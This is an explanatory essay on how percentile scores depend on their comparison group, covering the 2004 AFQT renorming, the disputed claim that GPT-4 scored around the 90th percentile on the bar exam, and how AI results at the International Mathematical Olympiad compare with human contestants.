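A score of 31 on the 1997 scale is equivalent to a 35 on the 1980 scale, and a 50 is equivalent to a 53. Keeping the thresholds at 31 and 50 under the new norms therefore had the same effect as keeping the old norms and raising the thresholds to 35 and 53.

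### The effect on applicants

Among first-time applicants for active duty in 2002, 84.3 percent scored 31 or more on the old scale and 79.1 percent did so on the new one, a difference of about 17,000 people. The Defense Department calls applicants "high-quality" if they have a high school diploma and score 50 or more. Their share fell from 52.7 percent on the old scale to 49.5 percent on the new one.

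These figures come from rescoring people who had already applied, so they are a forecast of the new rule's effect, not a count of people rejected under it. Segall used only first attempts, but applicants who narrowly miss a cut score often try again, and some who fell short on the new scale would have passed on a second attempt.

The effect differed by group, because more Black and Hispanic applicants had scores close to the cut.

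| Applicants | Percent at 31 or more, 1980 scale | Percent at 31 or more, 1997 scale | Percent at 26 or more, 1997 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| White | 90.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Black | 71.0 | 62.7 | 69.9 |
| Hispanic | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.3 |
| Men | 84.9 | 79.9 | 84.3 |
| Women | 82.0 | 75.9 | 81.2 |

The number of qualified Black applicants fell by 11.7 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for white applicants. With the cut score at 26, the declines shrink to 1.6 and 0.6 percent.

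Segall considered the change in the racial makeup of qualified applicants minor, since the Black share fell only from 15.6 to 14.7 percent. But not all qualified applicants enlist. Angrist estimated from the misnorming that disqualification prevented about 575 enlistments per 1,000 nonwhite applicants, compared with about 477 per 1,000 white applicants. If that pattern still held in 2004, the makeup of actual recruits changed somewhat more than the makeup of qualified applicants. His estimates come from men who applied about 25 years earlier, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

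### Whether the cut scores should have moved

The case for option B is that a cut score of 26 on the new scale would have admitted essentially the same people as a 31 on the old one, so the military could have expected the same performance from them. The two scales rank applicants nearly identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998 in a sample of about 26,000. Option B also had a precedent in the services' move from the wartime scale to the 1980 scale, when they adjusted the cut scores for their job-assignment tests so that the same share of applicants would qualify.

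Option B would have been awkward to explain. A minimum that drops from 31 to 26 looks like a lower standard, and a goal for the share of recruits above the 47th percentile is less intuitive than a goal for the share in the top half.

Segall also gives two arguments for higher standards. Military jobs were likely to become more complex and so need more able recruits, and the 1997 data had shown that there were more high-aptitude young people than the military had believed, which would make such recruits easier to find.

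The second argument is weak. The share of young people scoring 50 or more on the 1980 scale had risen by only about two percentage points, and the share scoring 93 or more had fallen from 7.9 to 7.6 percent. The clear gains were among people who would once have scored below 16, and a service with a minimum score of 31 would have accepted few of them in either year.

The argument from job complexity may well be right, but it has little to do with renorming. If electronics repair demands more than it used to, the military can raise its cut score on any scale by an amount based on training results. The 2004 renorming instead changed requirements by however much young people's performance had changed at each point on the scale. The entry requirement rose by the equivalent of four points because young people near that score had improved. Where they had not improved, such as at 70, an unchanged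 cut score was no harder to reach.

The main drawback of option C is a smaller pool of applicants, and Segall advised each service to test the higher thresholds on several years of past data before choosing. According to Hellerstein and colleagues, the Defense Department could absorb the loss because recruiting conditions were fairly good and the shift was fairly small. They add that the change caused "a great deal of consternation" and raised enlistment standards without a corresponding visible change in test scores. The published minimum was 31 both before and after July 2004.

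### Percentiles in the law

Congress has written AFQT percentiles into law, which limits the Defense Department's choices. After the misnorming came to light, Congress limited the number of recruits from Category IV, those with scores from 10 to 30. CNA describes the provision, section 520 of Title 10 of the US Code, as capping these recruits at 20 percent of the intake and requiring them to have high school diplomas. An older rule bars people below the 10th percentile.

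The new scale changed the effect of both rules in 2004, although Congress had not amended them for that purpose. Of the 2002 applicants, 1.4 percent scored below the 10th percentile on the old scale and 3.6 percent did on the new one, a difference of about 7,400 people. A score of 10 on the old scale is equivalent to a 6 on the new one. The share of applicants in Category IV also grew, from 14.3 to 17.3 percent.

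The Defense Department can change a cut score that it set itself, but it can't choose which score falls at the 10th percentile. When the law sets a minimum as a percentile, the score required depends on the reference population the test makers use. That score rises when the least able part of the population improves and falls when that part gets worse, even if the demands of military service stay the same. Hellerstein and colleagues therefore want an accurate and timely measure of the score at the 10th percentile.

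### Plans for new norms

The norms still date from 1997, so they are now older than the 1980 norms were when the Defense Department replaced them. Between 1980 and 1997, mathematics scores rose, electronics scores fell, and the score at the AFQT's 70th percentile did not change. Nobody can tell from those changes how far the norms have drifted since 1997, or in which direction.

Both national samples came from partnerships with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the National Longitudinal Surveys, a program that follows groups of Americans for decades. Screening tens of thousands of households to find young people is expensive, and a joint project lets both agencies share the search. The Bureau is preparing another youth survey, which it originally aimed to begin in 2026. Recruitment is now due to start in 2027.

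In September 2022 the panel of Hellerstein and colleagues recommended that the Defense Department test a new sample of 18-to-23-year-olds, separate from the main survey. Nearly all members of the main survey will be under 18 at the start, so the military would have to wait years for them to reach enlistment age. The department also needs new norms for grades 10 to 12 and would prefer a separate sample there too. The panel said the department could instead test members of the main survey as they reach those grades, or widen that survey to include people up to age 18.

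The panel wants the new sample to take the ASVAB under the same conditions as applicants, with the same test order, time limits and screen displays, and a supervisor present. The Defense Department has found that an important group of test-takers scores higher without supervision, so norms based on an unsupervised sample would be too demanding for applicants who take the supervised test. The department is also considering adding tests of computing knowledge, abstract reasoning and working memory to the ASVAB. If it does, the panel advises a separate study to link the old and new versions.

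The panel calls periodic rescaling a normal part of running a test, but warns that it upsets the people who depend on the scores. It asks the department to measure the shift first and then weigh the drawbacks of rescaling. The department could use new data without adopting a new score scale, for instance by publishing an up-to-date table of where today's young people stand while continuing to report applicants' scores on the 1997 scale.

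It is unclear whether the Defense Department will carry out these recommendations. The 1980 data came into use four years after testing, and the 1997 data after seven. At that pace, a sample tested in 2027 would supply the official percentiles in 2031 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2034, when the youngest members of the 1997 sample will be 55.

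## The bar exam: one score, several percentiles

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced GPT-4, then its most capable language model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) claimed that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Many news outlets and some legal scholars repeated the claim, but critics traced the percentile back to a particular group of people. OpenAI did not provide the sample, its date or the full conversion table for the bar exam, all of which the AFQT's makers publish for their test.

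### The exam and the score

GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes and most US states use. Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, both law professors, ran the test with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company. The final version of their paper, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, gives this breakdown:

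| Part | Content | Time | Points available | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 | 157 |
| Multistate Essay Examination | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 | 84 |
| Multistate Performance Test | 2 practical writing tasks | 3 hours | 80 | 56 |
| Total | | 12 hours | 400 | 297 |

OpenAI's report gives the total as 298, with one more point on the multiple-choice part. Each state sets its own passing score, from 260 to 273, and candidates generally don't need a minimum score on any one part.

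GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 68 percent for students using NCBE's practice platform. Its score on the written half is a simple proportion. The researchers' grades averaged about 4.2 out of 6, or 70 percent, which becomes 140 of 200 points. This doesn't establish what a 4.2 would have earned on a real exam, because examiners convert written grades to the multiple-choice scale so that both halves have about the same mean and standard deviation. The value of a 4.2 then depends on how well the other candidates wrote. The proportional method does look reasonable near the cut score, since most states treat a 4 as a pass and a 4 becomes 133 points, about half of what a candidate needs in total.

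### Where the 90th percentile came from

NCBE did not publish percentiles for the UBE, and states almost always reported only pass rates. OpenAI's report cites sources for the percentiles on its other exams, but Eric Martínez found nothing on the bar exam in those references. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), he writes that the most likely source of OpenAI's bar exam percentile is a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues. In that footnote, they used "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" to put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile and ChatGPT below the 10th.

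The chart came from Illinois, which gave its own similar exam and published percentiles for it before adopting the UBE in July 2019. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies the February 2019 chart as the researchers' benchmark. The "test takers" in OpenAI's claim were therefore people who had taken a slightly different exam, in one state, four years earlier. On that chart, a score of 290 is at the 85th percentile and 300 is at the 90th, which puts 298 at about the 89th.

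OpenAI also placed the older GPT-3.5, which scored 213 points, at about the 10th percentile. Martínez placed that score at the 2nd percentile using the February chart, which OpenAI also appears to have used. On that chart, the percentile gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was larger than OpenAI reported.

February candidates are an unusual group because many have already failed the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. In February 2023, 35 percent of the state's repeaters passed, compared with 62 percent of its first-timers. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, just below the 266 that Illinois now requires. The state's February pass rate was still low in 2026, at 41 percent, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*.

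### July candidates, first-timers and people who passed

Most new law graduates take the exam in July. The latest July chart Martínez could find, from 2018, has a median of about 282 and puts GPT-4's score at the 68th percentile. The same score ranks in the top 11 percent or the top 32 percent, depending on which of two Illinois sittings, seven months apart, is used for comparison.

Repeaters also take the exam in July. They make up about 23 percent of July candidates nationally and average 16 points less than first-timers on the multiple-choice part. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-timers alone, but he had no table of their scores, so his percentiles from here on are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve.

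For the mean, he started with NCBE's figure of 143.8 for first-timers on the multiple-choice part. He assumed the same mean for the written half, giving a total of 287.6. He worked out the standard deviation from New York's cut score and pass rate:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the cut score, μ is the mean, and z is the point on the bell curve below which the failing candidates lie. He doesn't report σ, but his percentile table implies that it is about 35. GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers.

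To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every score below 270, the most common cut score. His table puts 270 at the 31st percentile of first-timers, so GPT-4's percentile among those who remain is

100 × (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 45

He reports the 48th percentile in his abstract and discussion but the 45th in his results section. The same calculation explains the difference, since it gives the 48th percentile for a score of 300. The 45th is correct for 298, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later paper on training models for the exam, repeats that figure.

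| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th | Illinois chart, 2019 |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th | Illinois chart, 2018 |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | Estimate |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | Estimate |

The first-timer estimate for the whole exam is fairly robust. Martínez combined a national mean with one state's pass rate, so his standard deviation could be wrong, but a value of 30 would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile and a value of 40 would put it at the 60th. The true value is more likely to be below 35 than above it. His table implies a standard deviation of about 18 for each half of the exam, so the standard deviation of the total could reach 35 only if candidates' scores on the two halves were almost perfectly correlated.

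The estimate for people who passed is less stable. The same range of σ moves it between the 41st and 49th percentiles, and the choice of cut score also changes it. In a state that passes people at 260, GPT-4 would be at about the 51st percentile of those who passed.

The 15th percentile on the written half is the least reliable number in the table. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with fewer than 135 points on that half, as if they had all failed the exam. Many such people pass, because a strong multiple-choice score makes up for weak essays. He concedes that the assumption is implausible but argues that the errors on the two halves should balance out. Even if they do, the written figure is still unreliable on its own. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7, for example, the same bell curves would put GPT-4's 140 points at about the 20th percentile of people who passed overall,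 which is still a poor result.

### Doubts about the essay grades

All these percentiles depend on the score of 298 being correct. Martínez tested the multiple-choice half by running GPT-4 on the questions 50 times with prompts like those Katz and colleagues had used. GPT-4 got 75.6 percent right, practically the same result as theirs.

The score varied considerably with the prompt. Accuracy fell to 70.9 percent with a bare instruction to answer the question and rose to 79.5 percent with worked examples and a detailed prompt. Among first-time test takers, those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles on the multiple-choice part. Reports of an AI system's bar exam percentile should therefore state the prompt as well as the comparison group.

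Martínez could not check the written half in the same way, because its grades depend on human judgment. He raised three objections to how Katz and colleagues had assigned them:

- NCBE gives graders detailed guidelines and a point sheet for each question. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland. Those came from candidates who passed, but Maryland doesn't say what grades they received.
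- Official graders train on bar exam grading. Two of the paper's own authors, a law professor and a practicing attorney, graded GPT-4's answers, and the paper doesn't mention any such training.
- Official graders first mark 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them, until they agree on what each grade means. The two authors knew they were grading GPT-4.

Katz and colleagues acknowledged they couldn't reproduce official grading. They said they had graded conservatively and debated each score, and that outside lawyers who saw samples gave grades as high or higher. They also published the answers so readers could judge them. These precautions make a large grading error unlikely, but they don't show what grade a trained examiner would have given.

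Another difference, which Martínez doesn't list, is that the researchers gave GPT-4 each essay question one subquestion at a time, while human candidates get the whole question at once. The researchers split the questions because GPT-4 then wrote more detailed answers.

Small grading errors can change the percentile a lot. Martínez calculated that nine fewer points on the written half, equivalent to less than 0.3 on the six-point grading scale, would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile of first-timers to the 24th on that half. On the whole exam, it would fall from the 62nd percentile of first-timers to about the 52nd, and from the 45th percentile of those who passed to about the 30th. He also found the essay grades surprising because GPT-4 had done much worse on other writing exams in OpenAI's report.

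### The researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile figure, telling Reuters in May 2023 that it was conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and the comparison group had taken the exam before the Covid-19 pandemic. They said there was anecdotal evidence that the pandemic had harmed law students' learning, so more recent candidates would be easier to beat.

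Neither argument is about the choice of February. On the July chart, the 90th percentile is at about 320 points, 22 more than GPT-4 scored. To gain all 22 points on the written half, GPT-4 would have needed an average grade of nearly 4.9 instead of 4.2.

The pandemic argument may be right that July candidates' scores fell, but they would have had to fall by about 11 points on each half of the exam for 298 to reach the 90th percentile. The 2022 NCBE figures that Martínez cites imply a national July average of about 140 on the multiple-choice half. In July 2018, half of the median Illinois score was 141. Comparing a national mean with one state's median is rough, but it doesn't suggest a fall anywhere near 11 points.

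The final version of the paper does not give an overall percentile in its main text. It reports that GPT-4 scored about 297 and passed in every state that uses the exam. That claim is criterion-referenced, so it needs no comparison group, and doubts about the grading weaken it less than they weaken any of the percentiles. GPT-4 earned 157 points from multiple choice, so it needed only 116 on the written half, an average grade of about 3.5, to reach even the highest cut score of 273.

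### "Better than most candidates" and "as good as a lawyer"

July takers are the natural comparison for the claim that GPT-4 did better than most candidates. They are the larger and more typical group, and the one a reader is likely to picture on hearing "test takers." First-timers are a sensible alternative if each person should be counted once. GPT-4 scored higher than about 68 percent of July takers and about 62 percent of first-timers, so the claim is true of the exam as a whole. On the written half, it scored slightly below the middle of both groups.

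A percentile calculated among February takers supports only a claim about February takers. OpenAI could accurately have written that GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile of people who took the Illinois exam in February 2019.

The claim that an AI is "as good as a lawyer" requires comparing it with people who passed the bar exam rather than everyone who took it, because people who fail don't become lawyers unless they pass later. Some coverage mixed up the two comparisons. Cyprus Mail's *Bar exam score shows AI can keep up with 'human lawyers'* mentions lawyers in its headline but opens by saying that AI can outperform most law school graduates on the exam. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, went further and said the result proved that an AI program could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

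Among the groups with data, people who passed the bar exam are the most similar to lawyers. GPT-4 scored slightly below their median on the whole exam and far below it on the written half, which Martínez argues is the part most like a lawyer's daily work.

Still, people who have just passed the bar exam are not a sample of working lawyers. Nobody in this dispute had tested lawyers with ten years in practice, who might well score lower than recent graduates but do the job better. Candidates also have little reason to aim above the cut score, since a 330 earns the same license as a 275. The gap between GPT-4's score and a typical new lawyer's is therefore less informative than it would be on a test where every extra point counts.

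### Later models

Newer systems do much better on the multiple-choice questions. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 questions. GPT-4 would have missed about 49 at its 2023 accuracy. Descrybe sells a competing legal AI system, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the three systems' scores.

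Descrybe's figures are counts of right answers, not percentiles. As a rough guess, extending Martínez's conversions from accuracy to scores in a straight line would put 177 correct answers, the lowest of the three results, at about the 97th percentile of first-timers on the multiple-choice part. The estimate assumes the questions were about as hard as the ones GPT-4 answered, and it doesn't cover the written half.

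Other researchers also use bar questions as an ordinary benchmark. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of large models, scores models by their accuracy on 608 of them. GPT-4's old percentile still circulates. LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *Uniform Bar Exam*, lists GPT-4, the only model on it, as the leader "with a score of 0.900". That number is GPT-4's percentile written as a fraction. GPT-4 actually earned 298 of 400 points, or 0.745.

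Law school exams offer a more recent comparison on written work. In spring 2025, University of Maryland professors graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that o3 got three A+s, while GPT-4-turbo's grades three semesters earlier ranged from B+ to D. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that in 2026 GPT-5.5 got two A+s, one B+ and grades in the A range on the other exams.

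The professors thought GPT-5.5 might have done slightly worse than o3, depending on the measure. But a grade on a curve is a rank within one class, and the 2025 and 2026 classes were different, so a small change can't be attributed to the model. The design does answer one of Martínez's objections, because the same people graded the AI system and the students.

### The NextGen exam and its new scale

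In July 2026, ten jurisdictions replaced the old bar exam with the NextGen UBE, while 44 kept the old one. Illinois, whose charts were the source of GPT-4's percentiles, won't switch until February 2028 (Illinois Supreme Court, 2025).

On the old exam, GPT-4's 298 represents the same level of performance from one sitting to the next because NCBE equates scores, but its percentile can change. NCBE (2026) announced that the national mean on the multiple-choice part fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. Examiners scale written scores to the multiple-choice scores, so the mean total probably fell by about 3.4 points, enough to raise the percentile of a 298 by about four points. Part of the fall may reflect which states had switched to the new exam.

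NextGen scores run from 500 to 750. Chen, Wang and Kane (2025) write in *The Testing Column* that NCBE deliberately chose a range different from those of the old exam, the SAT and the law school admission test. The content has changed too. Standalone multiple-choice questions now count for 49 percent of the score, performance tasks for 30 percent, and sets of linked questions about one situation for 21 percent, according to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*.

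GPT-4's old percentiles still describe how it compared with people who took the old exam, but no published table converts them to the new scale. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) matches old scores with new ones only between 260 and 270, which become 610 to 620. Extending the pattern would turn GPT-4's 298 into 648, but there is no good reason to extend it. NCBE's *Recommended Passing Score Range for the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination (NextGen UBE)* (2025) explains that the table combines statistical matching with policy considerations and expert judgments about what a barely qualified lawyer should know. NCBE built it to help states set their cut scores.

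A wider conversion may be possible for people. NCBE gave a trial version of the NextGen exam in October 2024 to candidates who had taken the old exam that July, so it has both scores for each of them. Applying their results to GPT-4 would be risky because GPT-4 earned 158 points on multiple choice and 140 on writing, while the average candidate scores about the same on both. The NextGen exam tests and weights those skills differently, so two candidates with equal totals on the old exam can get different totals on the new one. The only sound way to get a NextGen score for an AI system is to have it take the NextGen exam.

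The new exam provides an official national comparison, which was not available in 2023. Score reports include a "National Percent Below", the percentage of candidates at the same sitting who scored lower. In his *Testing Column* (2026), NCBE's head of psychometrics, Bob Schwartz, warns against comparing these figures across sittings, because the same score can rank quite differently in February and July. Readers of OpenAI's claim were likely to make this mistake.

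The first national comparison group could include candidates from at most ten jurisdictions, and Washington State had to scrap its first NextGen exam, as Hill (2026) reports in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*. More states will join in stages until July 2028, so the comparison group will keep changing even if law graduates do not.

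## Olympiads and programming contests: ranking against a selected field

A student can enter the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) only as one of six members of a national team, whereas most people who finish law school in the US can sit the bar exam. A rank among IMO contestants is therefore a rank within a much more selected group than a rank among bar candidates. AI developers usually report their IMO results as medals, such as "gold-medal level". The IMO awards medals by rank, so the score needed for one changes from year to year.

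### How contestants reach the IMO

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly exam of six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Contestants write full proofs, each scored out of 7, for a maximum of 42 points. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each country can send up to six contestants and should choose them through a national olympiad or something similar. They must be under about 20 and still at school, which rules out university students and professional mathematicians.

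About 300,000 students a year enter the competitions that lead to the US national team, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Six of them go to the IMO, or one entrant in 50,000. Some entrants live in other countries and can't join the US team, so an American's chances are a little better. The entrants are not typical students, since most teenagers never enter a mathematics competition.

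Let q be the share of entrants selected for the field. If everyone selected were better than everyone left out, the top share p of the field would be the top share p × q of all entrants. With p = 0.10 and q = 1/50,000, the top 10 percent of the field would be the top 1 in 500,000 entrants.

That calculation works within one country at best, because every country gets the same six places. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) shows that all six members of the UK team scored at least 22 points. A score of 22 was at the 76th percentile of the field. The seventh-best British student did not compete but would probably have beaten more than half of the contestants. The 666 contestants were roughly the best six from each of 117 countries. Any given score would have a lower percentile among the best 666 school-age mathematicians in the world.

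The selected field is still hard to beat. The US team selection takes one entrant in 50,000, yet one member of the 2026 team won a bronze medal, which places that student between the 53rd and 76th percentiles of the IMO.

An AI system's rank can vary just as much from one field to another. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests language models on newly released competition problems, reported that the best models outperformed the top 1 percent of human participants on some of the contests it covered. On that year's IMO, models scored below 40 percent, or less than 17 points, which put them in the lower half of the field. A bronze medal took 19 points. Part of the gap arises because the IMO requires proofs.

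### Medals are percentile cuts

The regulations say that no more than half the contestants should get a medal, unless two thirds of the Jury (the leaders of the national teams) agree to more. Gold, silver and bronze medals should be in a ratio of about 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to a sixth of a half, or one contestant in twelve:

| Medal | Share of the field | Lowest percentile that earns it |
|---|---|---|
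| Gold | 1/12 | about 92nd |
| Silver | 2/12 | 75th |
| Bronze | 3/12 | 50th |

The International Mathematical Olympiad also publishes percentiles. Its *Team Score Distribution* pages for 2026 put 29 points at 94.1 percent, 22 points at 76 percent and 16 points at 53 percent. These figures fit the "at or below" rule exactly. For example, a contestant with 29 points shared 40th place, so 39 of the 666 contestants did better and the other 627, or 94.1 percent, scored 29 or below.

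Ties prevent the medals from matching the ideal shares. In 2026, half the field was 333 contestants, but 36 contestants had exactly 16 points, so the Jury had to choose between 313 medals and 349. It chose 349, and more than half the field has received medals every year since 2023. Since 2015 the Jury has debated such choices using charts that show medal numbers but not scores, so that leaders can't easily vote for their own students. In *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, Myers (2026) compared past decisions with several formulas and found no consistent rule behind them. In 2024 the Jury gave 58 golds, while some of the formulas would have given 46.

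In the next table, the medal counts for 2026 come from Myers and the cutoffs come from the British team's page. The figures for the two earlier years come from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*. The last column lists prominent AI results on each year's problems.

| Year | Contestants | Gold cutoff | Golds | Share with gold | AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | 58 | 9.5% | 28 (Google DeepMind) |
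| 2025 | 630 | 35 | 72 | 11.4% | 35 (Google DeepMind), 35 (OpenAI) |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | 55 | 8.3% | 42 (Huawei), 42 (Xiaohongshu), 30 (Nvidia) |

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its gold-level score, states that approximately 8 percent of contestants receive gold. That is the usual share under the rules, but 11.4 percent of contestants received gold in the 2025 contest.

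Medals also don't show how far apart two results are. Google DeepMind's system scored 28 points in 2024, earning a silver. Only the 58 gold medalists scored higher, so it was at the 90.5th percentile. A contestant at the 76th percentile that year would also have earned a silver.

### Which medal a score would have earned in other years

The silver cutoffs were 22 points in 2024, 28 in 2025 and 23 in 2026. Applying each year's cutoffs to all the AI scores gives the following medals:

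| AI score | By 2024 cutoffs | By 2025 cutoffs | By 2026 cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Silver | Silver | Silver |
| 30 (Nvidia, 2026) | Gold | Silver | Gold |
| 35 (Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025) | Gold | Gold | Gold |
| 42 (Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026) | Gold | Gold | Gold |

Only Nvidia's medal changes within these three years. Over a longer period, the medal for the score of 28 changes too, since that score would have earned gold in 2017, when the cutoff was 25, and in 2021, when it was 24.

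Nvidia's gold and Google DeepMind's silver were only two points apart. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, for a total of 30. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry had also solved four problems, for 28 points. The gold cutoff was 29 in both years, so Nvidia's system would have missed gold without the partial credit.

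But would Nvidia's system really have won only silver in 2025? The table assumes it would have scored 30 on that year's problems, and there is no reason to expect that. Suppose, as a simplification, that a score is ability minus the difficulty of the exam. Let m be the AI system's ability, a the ability of a contestant right at the gold cutoff, and d the difficulty. Compared with the cutoff of its own year, the system's margin is

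(m − d) − (a − d) = m − a

and difficulty drops out. Compared with the cutoff of another year, which has ability a′ and difficulty d′, the margin is

(m − d) − (a′ − d′) = (m − a′) + (d′ − d)

so the result includes the difference in difficulty between the two exams. Nvidia's 30 is 5 points short of the 2025 cutoff. If the cutoff was 6 points higher in 2025 only because the problems were easier, the system would have gained those 6 points as well and won gold. If it was higher only because the contestants were stronger, silver is right.

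Contestants earned 43.8 percent of the available points on average in 2025, up from 38.2 percent in 2024, but without equating, the rise could reflect easier problems or stronger contestants. The IMO has no anchor test because its regulations ask for problems that no other competition has used. For this reason, a grader at the 2025 contest writes in *IMO 2025* (2025) that a perfect comparison of AI models a year apart is "essentially impossible."

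Most of the rise in 2025 probably came from easier problems. The gold cutoff went from 29 to 35 and back to 29, and the world's best students are unlikely to have become much stronger for one summer and then lost the gain. Difficulty ratings also support this explanation. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where an easy problem gets 5 and a "brutal" one 50. The IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five of the six were rated 25 or less and the sixth was rated 50. Chen's ratings are subjective, but they cover every IMO since 2000, and only one other year had as many problems rated 25 or less.

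The growth of the field matters much less. There were 57 more contestants in 2026 than in 2024. Even if none of the additional 57 had won gold, leaving them out would raise the share of contestants with gold only from 8.3 to 9.0 percent.

If difficulty explains most of the change, a percentile within the same year's field is the fairer way to compare systems from different years. By that measure, Nvidia's system did about as well as Google DeepMind's 2025 entry. Nvidia's system scored 30 points, more than 94.1 percent of the 2026 field. Google DeepMind's scored 35, more than 88.6 percent of the 2025 field. Myers's analysis implies that at least 37 people scored exactly 35 that year, so that score was at or above the 94.4th percentile under the "at or below" rule.

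Even percentiles don't fully adjust for difficulty, because problems that are easy for people are not always easy for AI. The first problem of 2025 had the lowest difficulty rating and needed only a simple geometric insight, but Epoch AI notes that none of the publicly available models tested by *MathArena* solved it. The experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did solve it, but they used paragraphs of algebra where Chen's argument took one sentence. The choice of problems can also hide progress. Google DeepMind's silver-level entry in 2024 solved a problem rated 40, while the two gold-level systems of 2025 solved nothing rated above 25. The 2025 exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so they had no chance to solve one of similar difficulty.

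Developers could avoid much of this by running an unchanged old system on the new year's problems alongside its successor. Both would face the same questions, and the old system couldn't have seen any of them in training.

### Graders and the gold cutoff

As with GPT-4's bar exam essays, it was unclear in 2025 whether graders had marked the AI systems' proofs in the same way as the contestants'. OpenAI had three former IMO medalists grade its entry, NDTV reported. Google DeepMind said IMO coordinators had graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students', and the IMO's president confirmed the score. However, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Normal grading involves confidential marking schemes, discussion with team leaders, and consistency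 checks between coordinators.

The dispute matters because 35 was exactly the gold cutoff. With one point less, either system would have won silver and fallen at least 5.8 percentile points, to the 88.6th percentile. Still, a small grading error seems unlikely to have decided the result. Epoch AI reviewed the five solutions and found no logical gaps, and graders are less likely to disagree about complete proofs than partial ones.

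Nvidia's system needed official graders to determine its partial credit. During the contest, its own checking software estimated a score of about 32, and a separate panel of AI models later gave roughly the same total. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from the two problems it hadn't solved, where both automatic checks gave too much credit. The margin over the gold cutoff was one point, so a two-point error was large enough to change the medal.

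### When the score is perfect

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced that an AI system had earned all 42 points at that year's IMO. Seven of the 666 contestants did the same, according to the AFP report in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. (The summary above the same report in NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* puts the perfect AI score at the 2024 Olympiad, which had a different field and different problems.)

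Once a system has every point, its percentile depends only on how many people also have every point. Under the "at or below" rule it is always 100. Counting only the people it beat, it varies with the year:

| Year | Contestants | Perfect human scores | Share of the field that 42 points beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 237 | 22 | 90.7% |
| 2025 | 630 | 5 | 99.2% |
| 2026 | 666 | 7 | 98.9% |

In 1987 the gold cutoff was 42, a perfect score, so an AI system could have placed no higher than the top 9.3 percent. This is a *ceiling effect*, in which a test can't measure differences in ability among the strongest test-takers because they all get the maximum score. The AFQT's top score of 99 has the same effect.

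The 42-point ceiling makes very different systems look equal. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu's perfect score came from dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three related models. The two larger models may be much better at mathematics, but they couldn't have scored higher. Deedy Das, an investor, wrote on LinkedIn that he had given the 2026 problems to four more systems and that all scored 42.

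The ceiling also limits experiments. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested whether a program for running AI models improved their IMO scores. GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, which moved it from bronze to gold by the 2026 cutoffs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with and without the program, so the test couldn't measure the program's effect on the strongest model.

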